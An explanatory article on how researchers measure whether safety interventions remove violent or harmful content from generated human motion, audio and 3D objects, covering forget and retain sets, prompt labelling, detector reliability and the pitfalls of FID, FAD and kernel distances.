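# Measuring whether a safety intervention works when no reliable harm detector exists: generated motion, audio and 3D objects

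## What is being measured, and why these outputs are harder to check than images

Generative models turn a prompt, usually text, into an image, a sound, a human movement or a 3D object. They learn from large collections of examples, and if a collection contains violent or sexual material, the model can reproduce it on request. An *intervention* is any change to a model, or to how it samples outputs, meant to stop it from producing a class of harmful outputs. Whoever makes the change must show that the harmful content is gone and that the model still works for everything else. For images, researchers mostly check the first with an automatic classifier that counts harmful outputs. For generated motion, non-speech audio and 3D objects, such classifiers are missing or have had little validation.

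### Motion, sound and 3D objects

A text-to-motion model produces joint positions over time, with no picture or camera. The usual format comes from HumanML3D, a public dataset of about 15,000 captioned motion-capture sequences. Each frame records how fast the body turns and travels, the height of its root joint, the position, rotation and velocity of the joints, and four yes-or-no labels for contact between the feet and the ground (Wang, Zhang et al., *SafeMo*, 2026). The harm under study is violence, such as a punch or a kick. *Human Motion Unlearning* (De Matteis, Migliarini et al., 2026) found violent actions in 7.7% of HumanML3D and 14.9% of Motion-X, a larger collection that draws partly on web video. De Matteis and colleagues accept that animators have good reasons to want a punch, but they worry about models released to the public, particularly where the motion drives a robot.

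A text-to-audio model produces a waveform, a list of many thousands of air-pressure values for each second of sound. Someone could pass off a realistic clip of gunfire and screaming as a recording of a real attack. A text filter can check the transcript of speech, but a scream has no transcript to check. *AudioGuard* (2026) notes that earlier audio safety benchmarks often omit non-speech sound events.

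Text-to-3D models produce a mesh (a surface made of small flat polygons) or a set of Gaussians (soft coloured blobs that together render as a solid object). *STAGE* (Dziekan, Spurek and Malarz, 2026) describes the two stages of TRELLIS, a widely used open model. The first stage determines which cells of a coarse 3D grid the object occupies, and the second fills those cells with material, colour and fine shape. The generated files can be used to make physical weapons. For *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) printed knuckle-dusters from generated files on a consumer 3D printer. The prints fitted an adult hand and punched clean holes in cardboard. The models in that study start from a photograph rather than text, but they produce the same kind of object. The commercial services in the study flagged three requests, or 0.28%.

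### How developers intervene

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on clean data, continuing the training with the harmful examples left out. This gives the model no direct signal to remove what it has already learned, so other methods target the unwanted concept itself.

Two of the methods come from image generation and need no training. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) changes the weights through which the prompt affects the output. It solves a least-squares problem so that "punch someone" has the effect that a harmless target, such as an empty prompt, had before. Penalty terms keep the weights and the effects of chosen safe prompts close to what they were. RECE extends UCE by searching for nearby inputs that still trigger the concept, applying UCE to those as well, and repeating this for a fixed number of rounds.

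De Matteis and colleagues adapted both to motion and added a new method, Latent Code Replacement (LCR). Many motion models build movements from a codebook, a fixed set of learned motion codes. LCR counts how often each code occurs in violent and in safe motions, ranks the codes by the ratio of violent to safe occurrences, and replaces the highest-ranked codes with randomly chosen safe codes plus a little noise. Wang and colleagues object that harmless prompts use the same codes, so everyday movements may change too.

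SafeMo first trains a small add-on to produce unsafe motions well and ordinary motions badly. It treats the resulting weight change Δθ as the "harmful" direction and subtracts a multiple of it from the original weights: θ_safe = θ₀ − αΔθ. One version uses a fixed α. In the other, a language model classifies each prompt, and α is set to 2.0 for prompts classified as unsafe and 0.05 for the rest, so that version's scores depend partly on the prompt classifier.

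The remaining family of interventions, guidance during sampling, leaves the weights unchanged. A diffusion model generates by removing noise step by step, and guidance steers each step away from the unwanted concept. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) points out that anyone with the code and weights can remove the guidance and run the model without it. A good score for guidance therefore applies only while the guidance is switched on.

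### Suppression and retained quality

*Suppression* is how much less often the harmful content appears in outputs after the intervention. *Retained quality* is how well the model still does everything the intervention was not meant to remove. To measure them, researchers divide prompts or data into a *forget set*, whose content the model should stop producing, and a *retain set*, whose content it should still be able to produce.

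*Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the ideal result. Suppose a training procedure A turns data D into a model, and D_f is the forget set. The *retrained reference model* is A(D without D_f), a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the edited model's outputs and parameters have the same distribution as the retrained model's.

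Retraining usually takes too much compute, but motion datasets are small enough that De Matteis and colleagues could retrain a model to use as a reference. They sorted the data by keyword, putting a sequence in the forget set if any of its captions contained a word from a list of violent terms. But they also show that "a man pulls his arm back and then swings it forward" can produce a punch without naming one. A punch with only captions like that would have stayed in the retain set, and the reference model would have learned it. Closely matching the reference is therefore evidence that a model has forgotten the forget set, but it doesn't show that the model is harmless.

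Neither suppression nor retained quality means anything alone:

| Model | Suppression | Retained quality |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs silence, or a frozen pose, for every prompt | perfect | none |
| Has had no intervention at all | none | perfect |

The case in the first row has parallels in published work. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists a plain black image among the trivial outcomes that satisfy a requirement to forget. In motion generation, De Matteis and colleagues found that UCE and RECE sometimes leave the figure standing still on violent prompts, and Wang and colleagues report nearly stationary outputs from the stronger version of SafeMo.

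Whether a motionless figure counts as a failure depends on what the developer wanted. Wang and colleagues aim to remove the unsafe meaning and do not promise a good substitute. De Matteis and colleagues also want the harmless part of a prompt to survive, so that a man who "dodges and then punches" still dodges. A frozen figure removes the punch, which satisfies Wang and colleagues' aim, but it also loses the dodge that De Matteis and colleagues want to keep.

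### Encoders, embeddings and contrastive training

Many of the substitute measurements start from an *encoder*, a neural network that turns an output or a text into a vector called an *embedding*, often a few hundred numbers long. Two outputs with nearby embeddings are alike in the respects the encoder captures. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

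Contrastive training places two kinds of data on one map. Take a batch of n motions with their n captions. One encoder embeds the motions, another embeds the captions, and the training procedure computes all n² similarities between them. Write s_ij for the similarity of motion i to caption j. The loss for motion i is

−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply near misses count. The loss is small only when the motion lies much closer to its own caption than to the other n − 1. Training averages this with the same quantity computed from captions to motions, and adjusts both encoders to reduce it. CLIP is the best-known pair of encoders for images and text, and CLAP is its counterpart for sound. The HumanML3D benchmark supplies a pair for motion and text.

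This loss rewards only distinctions that help match captions. If the captions describe a playful shove and a hostile one in the same words, nothing in the loss pushes their embeddings apart, and a score built on those embeddings will probably not distinguish the two shoves either. This matters whenever an encoder serves as the *evaluator*, meaning the encoder, detector, AI judge or person whose verdict is reported as the score.

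### How researchers score images

Image studies normally measure suppression with a *detector*, an automatic system that decides whether an output is harmful. In the standard method, described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025), researchers generate one image per prompt, run a classifier, and report the share of images in which it finds the erased concept. The survey calls this share the erasure success rate, although a lower value is better. For nudity, the usual detector is NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, and the usual prompts are the 4,703 user-written prompts in the I2P collection. The practice is settled enough that software now packages it. For example, the library presented in *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) runs twelve interventions against nine metrics, covering erasure, resistance to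 attack, image quality and retention.

Even for images, a single total can mislead. *ScaleErasure* (2026) reports 1,042 NudeNet detections on I2P for its base model and 646 for UCE, a drop of more than a third. But armpits account for 381 of the 396 missing detections, and detections of female breasts rise from 283 to 303.

Retained quality is also easy to misjudge, because erasure damages neighbouring concepts first. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) erased objects such as "cat", then prompted the model for look-alikes such as "tiger", with CLIP as the classifier. Before any edit, CLIP recognised the target in 86.5% of images and the look-alikes in 85.0%. The intervention Receler cut the target to 8.1% but also reduced the look-alikes to 65.4%. UCE kept the look-alikes at 82.7% but left the target recognisable in 41.8% of images. A retain set made only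 of distant concepts would have missed most of that difference.

### What would make a detector trustworthy

How far to trust a detector depends on its *sensitivity*, the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of harmless outputs that it passes. Both have to be measured on labelled examples of the kind of output being scored, because they vary from one kind to another.

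On generated images that Liu and colleagues had labelled, NudeNet caught only 56.9% of the nudity, though almost everything it flagged was correct. Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images in general, caught 5.8%. A model that produced nudity every time would therefore have a flag rate of about 6% under Q16, and its safety intervention could appear to have worked. *VisualErase* (2026) reports false positives on images from attacks against edited models, where NudeNet flagged blur, armour, covered people and puppets. For one attack, NudeNet gave a success rate of 30.5%, while a stricter rule found no recognisable nudity.

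Different detector settings may explain part of the conflict. *VisualErase* ran NudeNet at a confidence threshold of 0.45, *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) used 0.7, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) used 0.8, specifically to reduce false alarms.

The stricter rule in *VisualErase* illustrates what validation involves. *VisualErase* calibrated it on 83 images labelled without knowledge of which model had made them. The rule caught 15 of 19 harmful images and passed all 64 harmless ones, a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 100%. With only 19 harmful images, the 95% interval for the sensitivity runs from roughly 57% to 91%. The thresholds were chosen on the same 83 labels, so the true figures are probably somewhat worse, but a reader can at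 least estimate how wrong the detector might be.

Even that much is rarely possible with motion, audio and 3D objects. The first obstacle is a shortage of labelled examples. De Matteis and colleagues chose to evaluate violent motion partly because other sensitive motions are too rare in the datasets. Beating, one type of violence, makes up less than 0.2% of HumanML3D, or about thirty sequences at most. *TTA-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for text-to-audio models, found no existing data on toxic generated sound, so it adapted 150 prompts from I2P, added 150 new ones, and had people rate the clips. For 3D editing, *3DEditSafe* (2026) kept 20 of 1,434 unsafe prompts because few suited the objects in its ten scenes. With 20 prompts, one changed verdict moves the result by five percentage points.

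Time and context make labelling harder still. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) stresses that motion, unlike a static concept, unfolds over time. An arm drawn back may begin a punch or the throw of a ball, and a single frame can't show which. Sometimes even the whole sequence is ambiguous. De Matteis and colleagues concede that the same movement can be proper in martial arts training and harmful elsewhere. The prompt classifier in SafeMo makes mistakes on such ambiguous movements, marking some golf and dance descriptions as partly harmful. Sound has the same problem, since a scream in a horror film and a scream in a hoax can have identical waveforms.

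3D objects are also hard to check because image detectors can judge them only through rendered views. A knuckle-duster seen edge-on, for example, looks like a thin bar with no finger holes. Dziekan and colleagues point out that scores based on rendered views depend on the chosen cameras and do not distinguish a change of shape from a change of surface. Liu and colleagues ran off-the-shelf image moderators on the photographs fed to 3D generators, and the moderators caught between 0 and 27.3% of the harmful ones. Classifiers trained on the generated geometry itself did better, with F1 scores (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 0.7 to 0.8, but they still had trouble with harmless objects of similar shape.

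## Choosing the test prompts when outputs cannot be labelled automatically

Without a reliable detector, researchers usually label the prompt and assume that the label also applies to the output. For example, they count a motion as violent if its prompt mentions a punch. They do this because software can classify text far more easily than movement. But the label describes only the request, and the model may have produced something else.

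### Labelling by keyword

De Matteis and colleagues built their motion benchmark this way, using a hand-made list of violent words. HumanML3D motions have about three captions each on average, and a listed word in any caption puts the motion in the forget set. The rule marks 7.7% of HumanML3D as violent (roughly 1,100 sequences) and 14.9% of Motion-X (about 12,000).

Kicks make up 3.4% of HumanML3D and punches 1.7%, so these two actions probably account for about two thirds of its forget set. In Motion-X the largest groups are weapon use, at 5.0%, and kicking, at 4.9%, while stabbing makes up less than 0.2%. An average over either forget set therefore depends mostly on the common actions, and an intervention could fail on every stabbing prompt with hardly any effect on the score.

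Wang and colleagues followed the same procedure for SafeMo but had to rebuild the word list because the original code was not yet public. Their version reduces each word to its dictionary form, so "kicked" and "kicking" both match "kick". The two forget sets may well differ, which is a reason to be cautious about the paper's comparison of its own scores with the published LCR scores.

Keywords also catch harmless movements. One prompt labelled violent on the De Matteis and colleagues code page describes a man taking a run-up to kick something on the ground, as a footballer does. The unsafe prompts in SafeMo include a person walking with exaggerated backward kicks and another throwing something like a quarterback. With labels like these, an intervention gets more credit for suppressing harm if it ruins the quarterback's throw than if it leaves the throw intact.

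SafeMo uses a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, instead of keywords to classify captions. Using written rules and a few examples, the model labels each caption as safe (level 1), partly harmful (level 2) or harmful as a whole (level 3). Level 2 suits motion captions because they often describe several actions in a row, only one of which may be violent. A second prompt then tells the model to rewrite only the violent part of a level 2 caption, or all of a level 3 caption.

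The classifier can use the whole sentence, but it still flags too much. Besides the golf and dance captions mentioned earlier, in one published example the rewritten caption replaces a man throwing a dart with a man stretching his arm.

Using the classifier to choose test prompts creates a further problem, because SafeMo's gated version already uses the classifier to set its strength. If the classifier also picked the unsafe test prompts, they would all automatically receive the strong setting, and the test could never reveal a prompt that the gate had missed. SafeMo's main comparison reduces this problem by taking its labels from keywords, though labels from people would be better still.

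### Violence described without the word

The opposite error occurs when a violent movement is described without any violent word, like the arm drawn back and swung forward in the earlier example. De Matteis and colleagues call this implicit prompting. To test it, they had GPT-4 rephrase prompts for violent actions to describe the violence only indirectly. A kick became "A person swings their right leg back and forth".

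They compared the two wordings using FID, a distance between generated and real motions that should grow as a model stops producing realistic kicks. The scores below are for MoMask, one of the two motion models in their benchmark:

| Model | FID, prompts that name a kick | FID, reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| After LCR | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| Retrained without violent motions | 22.5 | 21.7 |

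LCR raises the distance by about 18 points with either wording, which is good evidence that its effect doesn't depend on the word "kick". This is expected, because LCR edits motion codes and does not change the text encoder.

This result is weaker evidence that LCR removes disguised kicks, because swinging a leg back and forth is also a common warm-up exercise. If the unedited model produced a warm-up, LCR damaged a harmless movement. The unedited model's score, 7.7 against 1.0, suggests that some of the reworded prompts no longer produced a kick even without LCR.

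The datasets may contain better test prompts. A motion goes into the forget set if even one of its captions matches, so some of its other captions probably describe the same movement without a violent word. People wrote those captions while looking at the motion, so there is less doubt about what they describe.

### Whether the unedited model produces the harm

If the unedited model rarely produces harmful output from a set of prompts, a low rate of harm after the edit is weak evidence that the edit worked. A prompt is therefore eligible for measuring suppression only if the unedited model sometimes produces harmful output from it.

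Suppose a tester has 100 violent prompts, and the unedited model produces a violent motion for 40 of them. After the edit, only 10 outputs are violent, a 75% reduction. A tester who checks only the edited model's outputs would report 90% suppression, because 90 of the 100 are harmless. But 60 of the prompts already gave harmless results before the edit.

| Violent outputs after the edit | Suppression, counting prompts only | Suppression, compared with the unedited model |
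|---|---|---|
| 40 (the edit did nothing) | 60% | 0% |
| 30 | 70% | 25% |
| 10 | 90% | 75% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

If a share b of outputs is harmful before the edit and a share e afterwards, counting prompts gives a reduction of 1 − e, while the true reduction is 1 − e/b. The difference is e(1 − b)/b. It is zero for a perfect edit and grows with e, so counting prompts overstates the effect of weak interventions most.

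Some video studies publish the rate of unsafe results before any intervention. *FOMO* (Rudnik, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that HunyuanVideo, an open video model, gave unsafe results for 53.1% of nudity prompts without an intervention and 55.8% with a negative prompt, which is text naming what the model should avoid. Someone who assumed that every prompt would otherwise give an unsafe result would have credited the negative prompt with 44% suppression, although it made the problem slightly worse. On violence prompts, the paper's own method cut the unsafe rate from 59.0% to 7.8%, a reduction of 87%.

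Scores before the intervention can also vary a great deal between actions. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* scores clips with a video-text encoder, which gives higher scores when the target motion is present. Unedited clips from the model CogVideoX scored 3.55 for "tackle" and 2.78 for "punch", but −0.30 for "kick". After the edit, "kick" scored −0.15, but this change is hard to interpret because the original clips may barely have shown a kick.

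The obvious way to find the starting rate for human motion is to have people watch the unedited outputs, much as TTA-Bench had people rate sounds from its toxicity prompts. The clips are short, and a few hundred would be enough for a useful estimate.

Without ratings, the published scores are only weak evidence of how many prompts are eligible. De Matteis and colleagues report how often a motion's own prompt is its best match among 32 candidates. For unedited MoMask on HumanML3D, this happened for 17.6% of violent prompts and 52.0% of safe ones. The model may be bad at generating violent motions, in which case many of the prompts are ineligible. Or the violent prompts may be so alike that a good kick matches several of them. A person could distinguish between these explanations by watching the clips, which isn't possible from the score alone.

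### Pairing outputs by prompt and seed

A generative model makes random choices, and a number called the seed fixes them. If a tester runs the unedited and edited models with the same prompts, seeds and settings, any difference in the results can't come from one model having easier prompts or luckier random choices. The human study in *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* used this design, showing volunteers the unmodified clip beside clips from two erasure methods, all made with the same underlying model.

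Pairing also shows which outputs changed. In the example above, 8 of the 40 violent outputs might remain violent after the edit while 2 of the 60 harmless ones become violent, so the total is still 10. A tester who looked only at the original 40 would report 80% suppression and miss the two new cases.

Keeping only the violent pairs can also make an ineffective edit look effective. Suppose every prompt gives a violent result for 40% of seeds, and the tester keeps only the prompt-and-seed pairs for which the unedited model produced violence, so the starting rate is 100%. An edit that has no effect on violence but disturbs the random course of generation, as a new seed would, returns the rate to 40% and appears to have suppressed 60% of the harm.

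To avoid this, the tester can choose eligible prompts with one set of seeds, then compare the two models on fresh seeds. Alternatively, the tester can rerun the unedited model with new seeds to measure how much of the apparent suppression comes from changing the seed alone.

Real edits can disturb generation this much. Rudnik and colleagues warn that even a subtle change early in video generation can lead to an entirely different scene. In their nudity tests, ESD, a method that fine-tunes the model away from a concept, had the lowest unsafe rate, 1.8%, but the similarity between its clips and the originals was only 0.20, compared with 0.65 for FOMO. When the edited and original clips differ this much, using the same seed controls for little beyond the prompt.

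Testers can also pair prompts. In one experiment, *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* matched "A person kicks another person" with "A person stands facing another person". When a tester runs both through the edited model, the first video should no longer show a kick, and the second should look the same as it did before the edit. The study used at most three prompts for each of its 20 motions, so its result for any single motion depends heavily on a few wordings.

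### The same kick in training and in an assault

All of this assumes that someone can tell whether an output is harmful by looking at it, which isn't always possible with motion. A HumanML3D sequence contains one body and no surroundings, whereas a generated video at least shows whether there is a victim. A taekwondo student and an attacker may perform exactly the same kick, and only the prompt supplies the context that distinguishes them.

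The motion benchmark doesn't fully resolve this. De Matteis and colleagues concede the point about martial arts, but their categories of violence in Motion-X include kung fu and taekwondo. One of their test prompts describes a person practising a high taekwondo kick and another describes a man boxing against an enemy, and both count equally as content to remove.

That is consistent if the aim is to remove the movement itself. De Matteis and colleagues propose releasing a safe public model and keeping an unrestricted one for professionals, and a public model with no kicks at all would fit that plan. Losing taekwondo would then be acceptable. If the aim is to prevent depictions of assault while keeping the sport, the taekwondo prompts belong in the retain set, and the same edited model would get quite different scores.

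Interventions also differ in whether they could distinguish a kick in training from a kick in an assault. LCR replaces motion codes. De Matteis and colleagues showed that one code stands for a high kick with the left leg and another for a lower kick with the right by inserting them into the sequence for a safe prompt, which made the figure kick. If a training prompt and an assault prompt lead to the same codes, LCR removes both kicks or neither. UCE changes how the model maps text to motion, so in principle it could treat the two prompts differently. So could SafeMo's gated version, if its classifier could tell them apart. A benchmark that reports sport, assault and incidental kicks separately would show whether either method does this.

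### Separate prompts for fitting and testing

Most interventions learn from examples of the harm. LCR counts the codes in violent motions, and SafeMo trains its add-on to reproduce such motions. If the test uses the same examples, a good score may only mean that the intervention works on those examples. The implementation by De Matteis and colleagues splits each of the training and test portions of HumanML3D into forget and retain sets, so that LCR can count codes in one portion and be tested on prompts from the other.

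Wang and colleagues measured the difference directly. They scored SafeMo on the unsafe prompts used to build the edit, which they call the unlearned set, and on unsafe prompts it had not seen. The scores below give the share of motions whose own prompt ranked first among 32 candidates, so a lower share indicates more forgetting:

| Version of SafeMo | Unlearned unsafe prompts | Unseen unsafe prompts |
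|---|---|---|
| No edit applied | 25.2% | 23.7% |
| Fixed strength | 20.2% | 19.6% |
| Gated by the prompt classifier | 9.5% | 8.7% |

The drop is nearly as large on the unseen prompts, so SafeMo has not just memorised particular sentences. The unseen prompts scored lower even before the edit, and without the unedited row a reader might wrongly conclude that SafeMo works better on them.

However, both sets come from HumanML3D and presumably contain similar kicks and punches described in similar words. A harder test would be to fit the edit on punches and kicks, then try it on stabbings or on captions that describe violence without using violent words.

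Prompts used to choose a setting count as fitting prompts too. De Matteis and colleagues tried LCR with different numbers of replaced codes, and the FID on violent prompts rose from 4.7 with four codes to 18.7 with 64. The retrained reference model scored 13.4. A developer who picks the number of codes that gives the score closest to the reference model's, then reports that closeness on the same prompts, will overstate how well the method works. Choosing the number requires a third set of prompts, which is hard to assemble when an action like beating has about thirty examples in the entire dataset.

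## Distances between sets of outputs

FID, which De Matteis and colleagues used to compare different numbers of replaced codes, measures how far a set of generated motions lies from a set of real ones, rather than scoring each motion individually. Researchers use the same calculation for images and, as the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), for sound. Normally they want a low score, because outputs that resemble real examples are probably good. To test suppression, they use real violent motions as the comparison set, which makes it much less obvious what score they should want.

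### The Fréchet distance

An encoder first turns every output into an embedding, so each set becomes a cloud of points. The calculation summarises each cloud by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. It then treats both clouds as Gaussian (bell-shaped) and computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the two centres. The second compares the size and shape of the clouds and is zero when their covariances are equal. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

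*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) also gives the general definition, which applies to clouds of any shape. It is the smallest average squared distance between partners that can be achieved by pairing off the points of one cloud with the points of the other. For two Gaussians, the formula gives exactly this number.

With a single coordinate, the calculation is easy to do by hand. Suppose the embedding is just the top speed of the foot in metres per second. The second term becomes σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁σ₂, or (σ₁ − σ₂)², so the whole formula is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². If real kicks average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, three imaginary models would score as follows:

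| Generated motions | Mean | Standard deviation | FID from real kicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower kicks | 3 | 1 | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| Faster kicks | 9 | 1 | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| A figure that never moves | 0 | 0 | 36 + 4 = 40 |

The slower and the faster kicks get the same score because a distance has no direction. If a model generated kicks harder than any real person's, its distance from the real kicks would also increase. FID is a squared distance, so the motionless figure, at 40, is twice as far from real kicks as the other two, not four times.

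Readers also can't tell from the total which term it came from. *CADMA* (2026) criticizes image scores for this, because when one model beats another on FID, its outputs could be more realistic, more varied, or both.

### Encoders and reference sets

The "I" in FID stands for Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Motion researchers kept the name but replaced the encoder with the HumanML3D motion encoder, which also supplies the retrieval and text-match scores for motion. For Motion-X, De Matteis and colleagues trained a new encoder by the same procedure. Scores from different encoders are on different scales, so an FID of 7 on Motion-X can't be compared directly with an FID of 7 on HumanML3D. For example, doubling the length of every embedding would quadruple every FID.

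FAD originally used VGGish, a network trained to recognise kinds of sound. Researchers now often prefer other encoders. *SsgCaps* (2026), which concerns generated sound scenes, notes that FAD matches human ratings better with PANNs, a family of sound-recognition networks. For music, *InvFlowFD* (2026) describes CLAP's advantage over VGGish as a key finding of recent work.

The reference set matters as much as the encoder. In music it is usually a large collection of studio recordings. Gui, Gamper and colleagues (2023) found in *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation* that a biased or low-quality collection can distort the score. A developer checking whether a model still produces screams would need recordings of real screams. If those came from old phones and the generated clips were clean, some of the distance would come from microphone quality.

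*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) advises readers to ask for the encoder, the reference set and the number of clips before believing any ranking. The number of clips matters because the formula behaves differently with small samples.

### Gaussian fits and small samples

Jayasumana and colleagues showed that the Fréchet distance can miss a large difference when the clouds are not Gaussian. They compared a single round reference cloud with a mixture of four smaller clouds, which they moved apart step by step while keeping the mixture's overall mean and covariance fixed. The computed distance stayed at 0.0 throughout, although by the end the two sets looked nothing alike.

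Real embeddings are not Gaussian either. Jayasumana and colleagues ran three statistical tests on the Inception embeddings of 30,000 photographs, and all three strongly rejected the Gaussian assumption. The embeddings of a forget set of violent motions probably form separate clusters too, because kicks and punches are such different movements. In principle, a model could then match the mean and covariance of those embeddings without producing a recognisable kick or punch.

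Small samples cause a different error, which consistently makes the estimated distance too high. If two samples of N numbers come from the same distribution, with standard deviation σ, the true distance is zero. But the sample means differ by chance, and their squared difference averages 2σ²/N. Squared differences are never negative, so they can't cancel out. The covariance estimates add errors of their own, and an embedding can have hundreds of coordinates, each of which adds more chance error.

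In *KAD*, Chung, Eu and colleagues (2025) measured how FAD changes with sample size, using 100 to 3,839 clips from AudioLDM, a text-to-audio model. FAD was far above its final value in the smallest samples, and the excess roughly halved each time the sample size doubled. For images, Jayasumana and colleagues needed more than 20,000 samples for a reliable FID. The HumanML3D forget set has about 1,100 motions, and only some of those are available for testing.

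Because of this bias, using fewer prompts raises the score. That counts against the developer in an ordinary quality test but helps in a suppression test, where a high score means success. The bias could matter most for rare actions. HumanML3D has only about thirty beating sequences, and thirty embeddings can vary in at most 29 directions. De Matteis and colleagues judge the removal of beating effective partly because FID is high, at 13.3, but they give no score for the unedited model on the same prompts. Some of the 13.3 may come from the small sample.

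Gui and colleagues reduce this bias by computing the score at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite one, but their method keeps the Gaussian assumption. In the four-cloud experiment, the extrapolated score was also 0.0 throughout.

### Kernel distances

Kernel distances avoid the Gaussian fit by comparing the points directly, pair by pair. They start with a similarity function, the kernel:

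k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here σ is the bandwidth, a setting that determines how close two embeddings must be to count as similar, not the standard deviation from before. The kernel is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. With x and x′ from the real set and y and y′ from the generated set, the squared distance, known as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

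If the two sets come from the same distribution, points are as similar across the sets as within them, and the MMD score is about zero. In the four-cloud experiment, the MMD score rose from 0 to 244.9 while the Fréchet distance stayed the same.

The Kernel Audio Distance (KAD) of Chung and colleagues applies this to audio embeddings, with σ set to the median distance between embeddings in the reference set. CMMD, from Jayasumana and colleagues, applies it to CLIP image embeddings with σ fixed at 10. Both multiply the result by 1,000 for readability. The averages leave out the comparison of a point with itself, so chance errors cancel over many samples instead of raising the score, though a single estimate can still be off. Chung and colleagues found that, with few clips, KAD varied more than FAD from sample to sample, but its error stayed smaller than FAD's bias.

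The kernel always lies between 0 and 1, so a kernel distance also has an upper limit, and MMD² can't exceed 2 before the multiplication by 1,000. A kernel distance for motion could show that outputs no longer resemble real violence. But once no generated motion resembles a real one, the last term of the formula is about zero, and a developer couldn't raise the score further by making the outputs stranger. Making them more like one another would still raise it somewhat.

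### Agreement with listeners and viewers

*Fréchet Audio Distance* (Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues, 2018) introduced FAD and tested it on artificially distorted music. FAD scores had a correlation of 0.52 with human judgments, which is modest but better than the 0.39 for the standard signal-to-distortion ratio.

Chung and colleagues used listener ratings of audio quality from a 2023 competition in which systems generated Foley sounds, the everyday sound effects that studios add to films. For each of nine systems, they compared the average rating with KAD and FAD under several encoders. The best rank correlation, where 1 means the two rankings agree exactly, was 0.93 for KAD and 0.80 for FAD. Encoders trained on music gave weaker correlations for both.

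With only nine systems, however, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.80 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.96, so KAD's advantage could be due to chance. *Optimal Transport Audio Distance with Learned Riemannian Ground Metrics* (2026) reused ratings from the same competition and obtained a correlation of 0.73 for KAD with the encoder that Chung and colleagues had found best. The result depended heavily on which version of PANNs produced the embeddings, and also on which clips were used to set the bandwidth.

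For generated music, the agreement can be much worse. *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025) collected people's choices between pairs of generated pieces. Standard FAD correlated at 0.14 with those preferences, compared with 0.62 for a new distance that used a different encoder.

FID can even give worse images a better score. Jayasumana and colleagues compared a full image model, Muse, with a version that stopped refining its images early. They generated images from 1,633 prompts, using the same seeds for both versions, and showed each pair to three raters. The full model won 92.5% of the comparisons but had the worse FID, at 21.40 against 18.42. Its CMMD score was better than the early-stopped version's, consistent with the raters' choices.

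In another experiment, they replaced a fifth of the codes that represent each image with random ones. The images were visibly damaged, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. This is a little worrying for motion, because LCR also works by replacing codes. The motion encoder may well be more sensitive to such damage than Inception is, which could be checked with a similar test using random motion codes.

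All these studies asked people about quality or preference, not whether distance from real screams tracks what they consider harmful. Listeners could rate a convincing scream and a convincing rainstorm equally highly, so even perfect agreement with their ratings would support FAD only as a measure of retained quality. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) describes these distances as tests of whether a generator can model the distribution it was trained to generate, whereas a suppression test uses them to check that it no longer can.

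### Two readings of the forget-set score

De Matteis and colleagues want an edited model's forget-set FID to be close to that of the retrained reference model, which never saw the violent motions. The edited model should fail at violence in the same way and to the same degree as the reference model. Wang and colleagues want forget-set FID to be as high as possible, provided safe prompts still work, and say explicitly that they depart from the earlier benchmark here.

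The scores below are for HumanML3D. The MoMask rows come from the AAAI version of the LCR paper. SafeMo builds on a different motion model, the diffusion model DiP.

| Model | Forget-set FID | Retain-set FID |
|---|---|---|
| MoMask, unedited | 1.164 | 0.041 |
| MoMask, retrained reference | 16.358 | 0.075 |
| MoMask with LCR | 15.659 | 0.050 |
| MoMask with ESD | 15.039 | 30.679 |
| MoMask with UCE | 11.860 | 0.090 |
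| MoMask with RECE | 6.952 | 0.144 |
| DiP, unedited | 0.440 | 0.250 |
| DiP, retrained reference | 3.002 | 0.301 |
| SafeMo, fixed strength | 10.288 | 2.224 |
| SafeMo, gated by the prompt classifier | 31.147 | 0.407 |

Which model does best depends on how the forget-set score is interpreted. If higher is better, gated SafeMo has the best score in the table. If the goal is to match the retrained model, gated SafeMo is 28 points from its own reference, while the unedited DiP is less than 3 points off.

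### Closeness to the retrained model

LCR's score is within 0.7 points of the retrained MoMask's, but this doesn't show that the two produce similar motions. Both scores measure distance from a third set, the real violent motions, and two sets can be equally far from a third while also being far from each other.

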